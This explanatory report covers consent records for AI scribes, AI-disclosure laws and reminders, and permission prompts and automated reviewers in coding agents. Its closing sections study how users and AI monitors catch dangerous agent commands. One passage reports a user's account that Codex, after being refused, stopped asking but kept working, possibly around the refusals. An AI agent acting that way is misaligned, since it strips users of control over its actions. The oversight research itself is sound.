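Three patients sued two California health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, in federal court on April 8, 2026. In the *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed by their law firm, Potter Handy, they allege that the hospitals had no system-wide procedure for asking patients for consent, did not require doctors to use a script, and provided no reliable light or sound to show that Abridge was recording. They do not allege that their notes contained false statements.

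The patients also argue that a spoken yes would not have been enough, because California's medical confidentiality law required written authorisation before the hospitals sent audio to Abridge. The authorisation would have had to name the recipient, the purpose, the information involved and how long it lasted, and tell patients they could revoke it. The California Telehealth Resource Center, however, advises that clinics need no written consent if they use the scribe only to support documentation for treatment or health care operations. If the patients are right, a hospital with a perfect record of a spoken yes would still be open to legal claims, and clinics would have to collect a signature before the visit.

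The complaint describes the three patients' visits in nearly identical terms and doesn't report what anyone in the room said. It alleges that staff or contractors associated with Abridge could review recordings to improve its AI models, but only "upon information and belief", meaning that the plaintiffs believe this but have no direct knowledge of it. The proposed class includes patients whom the hospitals recorded after they had declined, although none of the three describes declining.

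A lawsuit in Pennsylvania, which also has an all-party rule, names Allegheny Health Network and its parent company, Highmark Health. It alleges that health-care providers' use of AI breaks the state's wiretapping law (O'Brien, 2026, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*).

The case against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio is more about what happened to the recordings afterwards. A parent of two patients alleges that nobody mentioned the scribe, which the suit says doctors used in all kinds of visits. The suit also alleges that Abridge used recordings to improve its products, and that the hospital sometimes asked parents for consent without telling them this. Ohio requires only one party's consent to record a conversation, so the alleged use of the recordings may matter more in court than the alleged failure to mention the scribe. The hospital has responded more directly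 than Sharp did, telling Van Alstin (2026), for *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, that it strongly disputes the allegations and uses secure technology that complies with HIPAA.

If the Dayton allegation is true, a note reading "parent consented" could be accurate and still mislead. It would be true of a parent who agreed to a recording that would help the doctor write notes, but it would not show whether anyone had mentioned AI training. A useful record has to include, or point to, the words the person heard.

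### Meeting notetakers

Meeting notetakers transcribe and summarize video calls, as scribes do for medical visits. They often join the call as an extra participant. In *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits*, the privacy lawyer Ruehr discusses lawsuits over two of them. Plaintiffs allege that Otter trained its transcription software on users' conversations, and that Granola's notetaker joined video calls without the participants' knowledge. Ruehr advises companies to treat these tools as systems that capture communications and therefore carry wiretapping risks.

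Consent records for meetings are usually worse than those for medical visits. The company behind a notetaker can show when its customer created an account and accepted the terms. If that customer takes the notetaker into a call with seven other people, an all-party rule requires eight agreements, but the company has a record of only one. The host may announce the recording at the start, but anyone who joins late will miss it. Those who hear it have to interrupt the meeting in front of their colleagues to object, which few people will do. An attendance list and a message in the chat can show disclosure at best, because they establish only that participants had a chance to notice the recording.

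### The recording that the patient could not have

In Washington State, a patient named Gail Renee Raphael sought The Vancouver Clinic's AI-enabled recording of her telehealth visit, but a trial judge ruled that she had no right to it. The judge held that the audio served an administrative purpose and was like a doctor's handwritten notes, according to the American Medical Association, which calls this one of the first such rulings in the country. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* suggests that more litigation could follow.

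There is a reasonable argument for the ruling, since doctors have always thrown away the scraps they wrote notes from. If every recording counted as part of the medical record, clinics would have to keep far more audio for far longer, and many patients want the audio gone as soon as possible. But a recording, unlike those scraps, contains the patient's own words and not just what the doctor chose to write down. It is also the best evidence of whether the finished note is accurate, including on anything said about consent after the recording started.

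One trial judge's decision does not bind courts elsewhere, and the audio's status can change. McDermott's *All about AI scribes FAQs for health systems and providers* warns that busy doctors may put off finishing a note because they know a recording exists. The recording or transcript could then become part of the official record by default. Huang and colleagues want health systems to define in advance what counts as the official record, who can see the audio, and how long to keep it. A patient who agrees to a scribe could reasonably want to know these rules, because the clinic may be able to consult the recording in a dispute when the patient can't.

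### Records that would be harder to get wrong

Clinics could strengthen their records of consent by capturing it in the audio, building the question into the recorder, or checking with patients afterwards. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of these methods for scribes, so the times below are estimates based on how long the words take to say.

| Record | Extra time in the visit | What it shows | What it cannot show |
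|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic sentence | None | That a note exists | Whether anyone asked |
| Doctor ticks a box before recording | About 2 seconds | That the doctor claimed to have asked | Whether the doctor did ask |
| Patient says yes on the recording | 5 to 10 seconds | That the patient heard a question and agreed | Whether the patient understood or felt free to refuse |
| Patient taps yes before recording | 10 seconds or more | That someone tapped, and when | Who tapped, and whether they read the screen |
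| Survey of patients after visits | None | How often doctors ask, and what patients understood | What happened at one particular visit |

*Use of Voice Recordings in the Consultation of Patients* describes a California clinic that records consultations about genital surgery so that patients can keep a copy. At the start of each recording, the clinicians say the patient's name and state that the patient agrees to be recorded. They also note the agreement in the written record and keep a copy of the audio with the patient's medical records. With an AI scribe, it would be better for the patient to state their own agreement, because a doctor's statement only repeats aloud what the doctor writes in the note. The doctor would still have to ask before recording, then ask the patient to confirm briefly once it starts.

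With this method, a manager could listen to the first 15 seconds of 50 recordings in under 13 minutes and find out how often doctors had skipped the consent question. The main drawback is that the clinic has to keep some audio, which could resurface in audits as well as lawsuits, as Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* warns. Keeping it for thirty days would also be too short, since the proposed classes in the Sutter case go back one year for California patients and two years for patients nationwide. A clinic could keep only the opening seconds for longer and delete the rest on the normal schedule. The clips still wouldn't prove that patients chose freely, because a patient who agrees out of politeness sounds the same as one who is happy to be recorded.

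A recorder that won't start until someone confirms consent fits Ahpra's advice in Australia, and it may well remind a forgetful doctor to ask. But if the doctor does the confirming, the record can become less informative even as doctors ask more patients. When the box is optional, a doctor who forgot to ask may leave it blank, so a blank is some evidence that the patient wasn't asked. When the software requires a tick, every recorded visit has one, and the ticks don't show which patients were asked. Doctors who answer the same prompt twenty times a day would also soon tick it automatically.

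Having the patient tap the screen avoids that problem but takes longer, and each companion would have to tap it too. Software that detected a spoken yes would be quicker, but it would have to turn on the microphone before anyone had agreed, which could break the rule it was meant to enforce.

Asking patients afterwards takes none of the doctor's time. The day after a visit, the clinic could send a message to find out whether anyone asked permission to record, whether the patient felt able to refuse, and who the patient thinks has the audio. No other record described here shows whether patients understood or felt pressured. The Stanford survey shows that the method is practical on a large scale. If 400 patients replied and 90% remembered being asked for permission, the margin of error would be about three percentage points.

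Some patients would misremember, so this survey needs a comparison group, as the consent-form study did. If 10% of patients whose doctors did not use a scribe "remember" agreeing to a recording, the clinic knows roughly how far to trust the other answers. Patients who reply may also differ from those who don't. The clinic could count how many patients whose notes record consent say that nobody asked them. A high count would be a good reason for the hospital to remove its template, even though it could not prove what happened to any one patient.

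## Telling people they are talking to an AI

Telling someone they are talking to an AI takes less time than asking for their consent, because they don't have to decide anything. "You are chatting with an AI" is six words and takes about a second and a half to read. Even the shortest spoken request to use an AI scribe takes six seconds, and the patient still has to answer.

A notice, such as a line of grey text at the top of a chat window, is easy to miss because nothing happens if the customer ignores it. It helps only if the customer sees it and can act on it, for example by asking for a member of staff, checking an answer elsewhere or not typing in a card number.

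The four tests therefore apply a little differently. Someone reading a notice hasn't accepted anything, so they have nothing to refuse yet. They need to know that they are talking to an AI and be able to switch to a person. When the AI answers, the notice should also help them reject bad answers without making them distrust good ones.

### The European rule

The broadest rule is Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that users know they are dealing with an AI. The companies must make this clear no later than the first interaction. The duty falls on the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, not on every shop that adds that company's chatbot to its website.

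The rule has applied since August 2, 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed several other parts of the AI Act, but not this one. It also gave companies with generative AI already on the market until December 2, 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the text, images, audio and video their systems produce. A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

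Article 50 doesn't prescribe any wording. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) suggest a label such as "You are interacting with an AI system" or a spoken statement at the start of a call. Under the guidelines, it is not enough to bury a notice in the terms and conditions, merely call a chatbot an "assistant", or state that "this system uses LLMs", which names a technology without telling readers that they aren't talking to a person.

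Companies don't have to tell people they are talking to an AI if this would be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" in the circumstances. People in a hurry often don't meet that standard. The Commission wants companies to read the exception narrowly, since knowing that chatbots exist doesn't mean that someone will recognise one. A profile picture of a human or a natural-sounding voice makes the AI less obvious. Companies must also consider the age, disabilities and digital skills of their likely users. Because the test includes the context of use, a company whose customers mostly open its chat when something is going wrong could reasonably be expected to consider that too. Some law enforcement systems are also exempt, but not those that the public uses to report crimes.

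The rule covers only direct interaction with an AI. An employee who uses AI to help write replies doesn't have to mention it, as long as they properly review and send the messages themselves. The rule also doesn't cover transcription tools, so it probably doesn't require doctors to tell patients about an AI scribe, which listens to the patient but doesn't talk to anyone.

According to the guidelines, one prominent notice before the first interaction is likely to be enough in most cases, and too many notices cause "banner blindness". But the guidelines call for periodic reminders where users are more vulnerable or more likely to be misled, including with AI companions, health advice and complaints handling. The AI must also disclose what it is when someone asks or seems confused about it.

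### American laws and their timers

American states have mostly begun with companion chatbots, AI systems that can keep up something like a relationship with a user over many conversations. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve such laws, all of which require disclosure. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. More are likely, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year.

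New York's rule, in the State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), requires companies that offer AI companions to tell users, in speech or writing, that they are not communicating with a human. Companies must do so at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. An earlier version of the bill, also published by the State Senate, would have required a fixed text in bold capitals of at least 16 points, including a statement that the companion cannot feel human emotion. The final law lets companies choose the wording and type size, which makes the notice easier to fit on a screen but also easier to miss.

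California's first companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose the AI regardless. At least every three hours, it must also remind the minor that the chatbot is not human and remind them to take a break. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

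California will soon drop its three-hour reminder rule for minors. Adam's Law, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, replaces it with a notice "reinforced periodically during extended interactions", with no fixed interval (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of its new duties start on July 1 (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026), so California seems to have left six months with no required reminders for minors. After that, children's sessions will by default end after one hour, with a total of two hours a day, so a three-hour reminder would rarely have appeared anyway.

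Washington's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026) has the strictest notice schedule of the laws compared here. Every user gets a notice at the start and at least every three hours, and minors get one at least every hour. The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human. According to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026), Oregon's law uses California's reasonable-person test for adults and a three-hour break reminder for minors.

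California has a separate rule for AI-written patient messages, Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025. When a clinic uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information, the message must include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer goes at the beginning of a letter or email, stays on the screen throughout an online chat, and comes at the start and end of an audio message. Messages about appointments or bills need no disclaimer.

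Clinics also don't need to tell patients that AI wrote a message if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed it. This exemption may cover much of the AI-written mail that patients receive, because software often drafts replies for a doctor to approve. The exemption makes sense if the doctor checks carefully, but doctors who approve drafts all day can become less careful, and the patient will have no way of knowing.

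| Rule | Who must disclose | First notice | Reminders | Main exceptions | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Providers of AI that interacts directly with people | By the first interaction | No fixed interval; expected in riskier settings | AI is obvious; some law enforcement | Since August 2, 2026 |
| New York companion law | Operators of AI companions | Start of interaction, at most once a day | Every 3 hours | Business chatbots | Now |
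| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | If a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors | Every 3 hours for known minors | Customer service, some game bots and voice assistants | Since January 1, 2026; rules for minors end with 2026 |
| California Adam's Law | Operators that admit children | Notice suited to a child | "Periodically" | As SB 243, plus some college and workplace chatbots | Notices from July 1, 2027 |
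| Oregon SB 1546 | Operators of AI companions | If a reasonable person would believe it human; always for likely minors | Every 3 hours for likely minors | Customer service, patient care support and others | January 1, 2027 |
| Washington HB 2225 | Operators of companion chatbots | Start of interaction | Every 3 hours; hourly for minors | Customer service bots that build no emotional relationship | January 1, 2027 |
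| California AB 3030 | Clinics and doctors' offices | Start of the message | Throughout a chat; again at the end of audio | Message reviewed by a licensed provider | Since January 1, 2025 |

The timers produce odd results. A 15-year-old who talks to a companion for two hours and forty minutes in one sitting would see one notice in New York and three in Washington. If she split that time into four forty-minute conversations, New York would still require one notice, while Washington would probably require four, though the law doesn't define how long a break must be before the next message counts as a new interaction. Gluck points out the same gap in California's word "continuing", which leaves unclear how long a pause must be to restart the timer.

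### Whether people notice, and what changes when they do

People often miss labels that they can ignore. Advertising researchers have studied this for longer than AI researchers. In *Going Native* (2016), Wojdynski and Evans showed 242 adults a news page with an advertisement written like an article and labelled as paid content. Fewer than 8% recognised it as advertising. A second experiment, which tracked readers' eyes, found that about 90% looked at a label in the middle of the article, 60% at one at the bottom and 40% at one at the top. Chat users may notice labels more often, because a chat window is smaller than a news page. But these findings support the European Commission's advice to put the notice near the box where people type, since they have to look there.

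When people do take in a label, it often has less effect than lawmakers might hope. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They randomly told people that an expert AI had written it, that a human policy expert had, or nothing about who wrote it. Of those who got a label, 94.6% believed it. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect or how accurate people thought the message was.

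Altay and Gilardi (2024) did find that disclosure affected belief. In two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, people rated news headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them. This was unhelpful because the label had these effects whether the headlines were true or false, and whether a human or an AI had written them. The two studies' results may differ because readers can weigh the arguments in a policy message but have little to judge a headline by except its source.

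A general drop in trust doesn't help people tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose that, without a label, people reject 50% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. Youden's index, the difference between these two rates, is then 0.30. If a label makes them reject 60% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones, the index is still 0.30. To judge the answers better, people need something specific to each answer, such as a link to the rule it relies on.

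Two experiments from 2019 found much larger effects on behaviour, but they tested the simpler bots of that time. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to tightly scripted sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a bot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosing this before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%. In the other experiment, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a repeated game in which two players do best by cooperating. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost that advantage when people knew they were bots.

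It is hard to tell whether that fall was good or bad for customers. Some may have avoided a purchase they would have regretted, and others may have hung up on a good offer. The fall shows why a company might want to keep quiet about using AI. Luo and colleagues found that disclosing later in the call reduced the lost sales, but Article 50 now rules this out by requiring the notice no later than the first interaction. The loss was also smaller among customers with more experience of AI, so it is probably smaller today.

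More recent experiments with large language models find that disclosure changes how people feel about a message more than what they do with it. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,455 patients at Duke University's health system to rate replies to medical messages. Patients preferred the AI-drafted replies by 0.30 points on a five-point scale. Their satisfaction was 0.13 points lower when they were told an AI wrote the reply than when they were told a human did, and 0.09 points lower than when they were told nothing. More than 75% were satisfied in every case, so a clinic would lose very little by telling patients that an AI wrote the reply.

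The researchers showed the labels to people who were not in a hurry and had agreed to read. People who open a support chat probably behave more like those who skimmed the online consent form and remembered little of it.

### A hurried customer opens a support chat

For example, a railway might charge a woman in Brussels twice for a ticket, and she might open its support chat on her phone six minutes before her train leaves. The chat shows a photo of a smiling employee and the words "Hi, I'm Maya! How can I help?" Under the Commission's guidelines, the photo and the name make the AI less obvious, so the company needs a notice. The one it has added under the greeting takes about three seconds to read: "You are chatting with an AI. Type 'person' to reach our staff."

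A customer asking about a second charge may miss the line saying she is talking to an AI, because she is looking at the keyboard as she types and the line scrolls out of sight after a few messages. The chatbot replies that the charge will disappear by itself and that she doesn't need to do anything. If that is wrong and she must claim within 14 days, she may lose the price of a ticket.

Someone who reads only the first sentence of an AI notice would know that a machine had answered, but not whether the answer was right. An Air Canada customer had a similar problem when the airline's chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. The tribunal saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another wasn't. An AI notice would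 not have told him which part was accurate.

The second sentence of the notice gives her a choice between the chatbot and an employee. Suppose the chatbot solves 70% of problems in three minutes, and reaching an employee means a 20-minute wait and a five-minute conversation. Going straight to the employee takes her 25 minutes. Trying the chatbot first and switching if it fails takes 3 + 0.3 × 25 = 10.5 minutes on average. So a person in a hurry is often right to try the chatbot first, even after reading the notice. But the calculation assumes that she can tell when the chatbot has failed, and she can't if it gives her a confident wrong answer about the refund.

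A better design would repeat the offer when the chatbot tells her that she need not claim. That message could end with "An AI wrote this answer. Ask our staff to confirm it by email." She could tap that in a second or two before boarding and read the reply on the train, and the company would get a record of answers that its customers doubted. A railway chat that handles complaints is also one of the settings where the Commission thinks a single notice is unlikely to be enough.

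Companies can easily make it harder to reach a human, because they decide where the option appears and how long the queue is. An option to talk to staff would probably lose most of its users if it were two menus deep, as the reject button did when researchers moved it to a second screen. Of the rules in the table, only California's law on patient messages requires instructions for reaching a human. Most US laws on companion chatbots would not cover the railway's chatbot, because they exclude customer service bots.

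### The argument over reminders

The main case for reminders is that people can know a fact and still stop acting on it. Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, told Gothamist (*NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*) that people know they are using an AI but start to react as if it were human. He thinks the interruption can stop them from forming an emotional attachment. A notice at the start of a conversation can't do that three hours later. A reminder every three hours also takes only a second or two of the user's time.

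Research on gambling gives some support to interrupting users. Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014) studied an online casino that began showing a pop-up message to people who had played 1,000 slot machine games in a row. They compared about 400,000 sessions before the change with 400,000 after it. About nine times as many players stopped at 1,000 games once the message appeared, but they were still only about 1% of those who saw it. If reminders in companion chatbots work similarly, they would help a few heavy users and leave most unaffected. The casino's message told players how long they had been playing, which is closer to California's reminder to take a break than to New York's statement that the companion isn't human.

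The strongest objection to these reminders is that most users of a companion chatbot already know it is not human, and many chose it for that reason. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026), in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, argue that reminders could hurt the people they are supposed to protect. Someone who feels isolated and confides in a chatbot may feel lonelier when reminded that the only one listening isn't a person. This argument is based on related research, not a trial of reminders, but it is plausible enough that legislators should want a trial before they shorten the intervals between reminders.

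Frequent reminders also become easier to ignore. Gluck expects that some companies may find it simpler to show Washington's hourly notices to everyone than to work out which users are minors. Adults would then see three times as many reminders as the law requires for them, and would presumably learn to swipe them away sooner. Timed reminders also don't depend on what is happening in the conversation. A user may see one three hours into a harmless word game, but not when they ask a companion, twenty minutes in, whether it loves them.

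A chatbot's own words can also undo a notice. A label that reads "AI, not a human" does little if the companion tells a teenager how much it missed her. This is a good reason to regulate the conversation as well as the label, as Washington does by banning chatbots from claiming to be human. New York has gone further for children with a law signed on October 28, 2026, that takes effect on January 1. According to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), the law bars companion chatbots from suggesting to under-18s that the chatbots are real people with emotions or an actual relationship with the child. It also bans flattery, which is harder to define, and Gluck told the Associated Press that some of the law's broad categories could complicate enforcement.

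The European approach of tying reminders to events seems better than a timer for most adults. A notice that appears when someone asks "are you real?" or is about to act on medical advice reminds them that they are talking to an AI when it matters, and it appears rarely enough that they may still read it. But the software has to recognise these moments, and a company that profits from long conversations has little reason to make it good at that. A timer is crude but easy for a regulator to check. For children, a session limit, such as California's default of one hour, does more than a reminder because it doesn't depend on the child paying attention.

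A trial could settle much of this. Researchers could randomly assign users of companion chatbots to no reminders, a three-hour timer, an hourly timer or reminders triggered by the conversation, then compare their loneliness, hours of use and memory of the notices after a month. There seems to be no published trial like this. The closest requirement in the laws is in Adam's Law, which requires companies to test by January 1, 2028, and every two years after that, whether representative samples of children and parents can find and use a chatbot's safety features. Companies must document the resulting design decisions, but the clause doesn't require them to publish the results.

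## Permission prompts in AI agents, and software that answers them

A permission prompt is harder to overlook than an AI notice because the agent stops until the user answers. In a coding agent, an AI model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a command, and the program around the model either carries it out or asks the user first. The result goes back to the model, which proposes the next action. A long task can repeat this loop hundreds of times, so a programmer who started an agent to save time may spend much of that time answering prompts.

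### From the proposed command to the stored answer

In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks before most actions that change files, run commands or use the internet, but not before reading files in the project's folder. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* shows a typical prompt to run a project's tests, with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`) and four possible answers.

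| Answer | What happens | What Claude Code stores |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The command runs once | No rule |
| Yes, and don't ask again for `npm test *` | The command runs | A permanent rule for this project that allows `npm test` with any options after it |
| Yes, and switch to auto mode | The command runs | No rule, but software reviews later actions in place of the user |
| No | The agent stops, or carries on if the user typed a reason | No rule |

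In Claude Code, a "don't ask again" answer is permanent within the project if it approves a command, but lasts only until the end of the session if it approves changes to files. If the agent has chained commands together, one answer saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval, up to five, as Anthropic explains in a longer version of the same guide.

Anthropic offers the permanent answer only when the prompt can show everything that the answer would allow. But the prompt shows only the text of a command, and a command like `npm test` runs whatever the project's files define as its tests. If the agent or a colleague changes those files next week, the stored answer will cover the new contents too.

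The prompt lets users approve a command permanently but refuse only the current request. To refuse the command permanently, they have to open the settings and write a rule. Cookie banners that hide "reject" on a second screen add a similar extra step.

Refusing a request may also achieve less than the user intended. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one software practitioner described refusing several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex then stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals.

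### Prompts that few people could judge

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) report in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* that most approval prompts in commercial agents show the raw command on a single line. Some agents give no details and only ask whether to allow the action.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a permission prompt that is hard to read. A user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt contained a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched the file for both words. The prompt also had an option to allow `sed -i` without asking again, though that command can rewrite other files too. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in the script.

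The researchers collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, posted between February 2024 and March 2026 on software forums, social media and similar sites. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them (36%). In 80 of those, the agent's actions went ahead without anyone checking them, often because users had turned the prompts off. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to decide. At least six reports involved both.

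These numbers do not measure how often prompts fail, because people rarely post about a prompt that worked. Many reports also had more than one cause. The AI model's mistakes contributed to 168 of them, and weaknesses in the agents' built-in protections to 218. The reports show that two different problems make user review fail. Asking less often would help people who have turned the prompts off because they were tired of them, but would not make a long script easier to read.

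### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

Anthropic reports that users approve nearly every permission prompt. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives an approval rate of 93%, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives 97%. Anthropic did not explain how it calculated either figure, so the rise may not be a real trend.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That may be right, but someone who approves 97% of requests may have rejected most of the harmful ones or none of them.

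Automated reviewers can have high approval rates too. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's AI reviewer for Codex approves around 99% of the requests it reviews. That figure alone does not show that the reviewer is inattentive.

Anthropic also compares permission prompts with plans, in which Claude Code outlines the work before starting. Users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of permission prompts, so they are willing to say no to the agent. But the two rates would differ even if people read both carefully, because someone who rejects a plan may just want the feature built another way, whereas someone who refuses a command usually thinks something is wrong with it.

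Users' settings are better evidence that many have given up on prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Most of these rules were very broad, with 5% allowing any command and another 43% allowing any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

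Some of those users may have made a sensible choice, for example because they run the agent on a machine with nothing valuable on it. Others may have wanted the permission prompts to stop. The settings record that a user authorised the agent's actions, but not why.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

To find out how often people stop dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

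The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed, so sending every command to both would have caught 943 and missed 110.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. An independent team that picked its own commands might find a smaller gap. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and a developer whose company's database is at risk may read more carefully. Anthropic calls them professional testers, but they may not have been experienced programmers. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and these commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic did not report how often testers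 refused harmless commands, but if they refused 3% of them, as ordinary users do, their Youden's index would be about 0.11.

### Why the fall during a session matters more

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is much stronger evidence of habituation than the 97% approval rate, which may just mean that almost every prompt was harmless. Here every command counted was dangerous, so a careful reader should have refused all of them at any point in the session. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise.

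However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall compares different people. The comparison is fair if the research company chose at random when the command appeared, but Anthropic did not report whether it did. The testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Tiredness could also explain some of the fall, as could a reasonable belief that an agent would not suddenly make a dangerous request after 50 harmless ones.

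Even if habituation caused the whole fall, it explains only part of the failure, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Some may have arrived with a habit of clicking "yes", and others may not have understood the command or cared what happened in a test environment. Judging by this test, users would still miss most of the dangerous commands if Anthropic cut the number of prompts to a handful per session.

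Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session for harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Serious harm, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions themselves and in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who they were and what they were working on. The sample contained only flagged sessions, so these figures do not show how common harm is in ordinary ones.

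### An independent comparison

People did much better than Anthropic's testers in a study that no company or institution sponsored. Yan (2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*) asked people without a software background to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were needed for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The prompts described each action in plain language.

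One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. They blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, for a Youden's index of about 0.54. For another group of 44, an AI model first sorted the actions. Eight ran automatically, and each person decided on the other ten, which included all seven excessive actions. This group blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions and allowed 96.9% of the necessary ones, for an index of about 0.51.

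Yan's participants probably did better than Anthropic's testers partly because they could understand what they were approving, and partly because they answered at most 18 prompts. The tasks were also very different. Someone might reasonably decide they want travel insurance after all, and most of Yan's participants let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport, which doesn't seem reckless. Few people would knowingly let an agent run a clearly dangerous command.

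The second group answered 10 prompts instead of 18 but judged the excessive actions no better. Filtering out the routine questions did not make people more careful with the rest, at least over one short session. Both groups felt strongly in control, although they approved 40% and 46% of the actions that nobody had asked for.

Yan's participants who answered all 18 prompts spent 142 seconds on them, just under eight seconds each, which is about as long as the American browser study's participants spent on a cookie banner. At that speed, answering 100 prompts in a coding session would take about 13 minutes. Programmers have good reason to answer faster, because they see many more prompts than Yan's participants did and the prompts are harder to read.

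### What developers do under delivery pressure

Anthropic's test measured the effect of earlier prompts, not of a deadline. Salerno and colleagues provide some evidence on hurry from people's own accounts. Between June and August 2026, they interviewed 18 software practitioners who used AI agents, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

One interviewee, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, described telling the agent to generate it, thinking "I'm not going to read anything", then testing the result and shipping it. Another approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish. A third complained that constant prompts defeated the purpose of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

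In the survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. In addition, 42.1% said that time pressure, tiredness or too much information sometimes led them to skip the reasoning that agents display as they work, or to stop reading it early.

Yet 70.1% also said that they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with testers stopping fewer than one dangerous command in seven. The two groups were different, and people who volunteer for a survey about permissions may care about them more than most. But people also judge their own attention poorly, and clicking out of habit does not feel careless. Salerno and colleagues suspect that the 33.6% is too low for this reason.

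In the survey, 76.6% of developers said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This extra care helps only if the user can tell at a glance which requests are risky. A command that looks harmless but runs a harmful script would not trigger it.

Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. Someone who has approved 40 similar requests may trust the agent, or may have been in a hurry each time. In the second case, software that learned from those approvals would turn a habit formed under pressure into a standing permission.

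### How software reviews an action

In auto mode, a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code first applies any rules the user has written. It then allows read-only actions and edits to files in the working folder, with a few exceptions. Most other actions, mainly commands and network requests, go to the reviewer.

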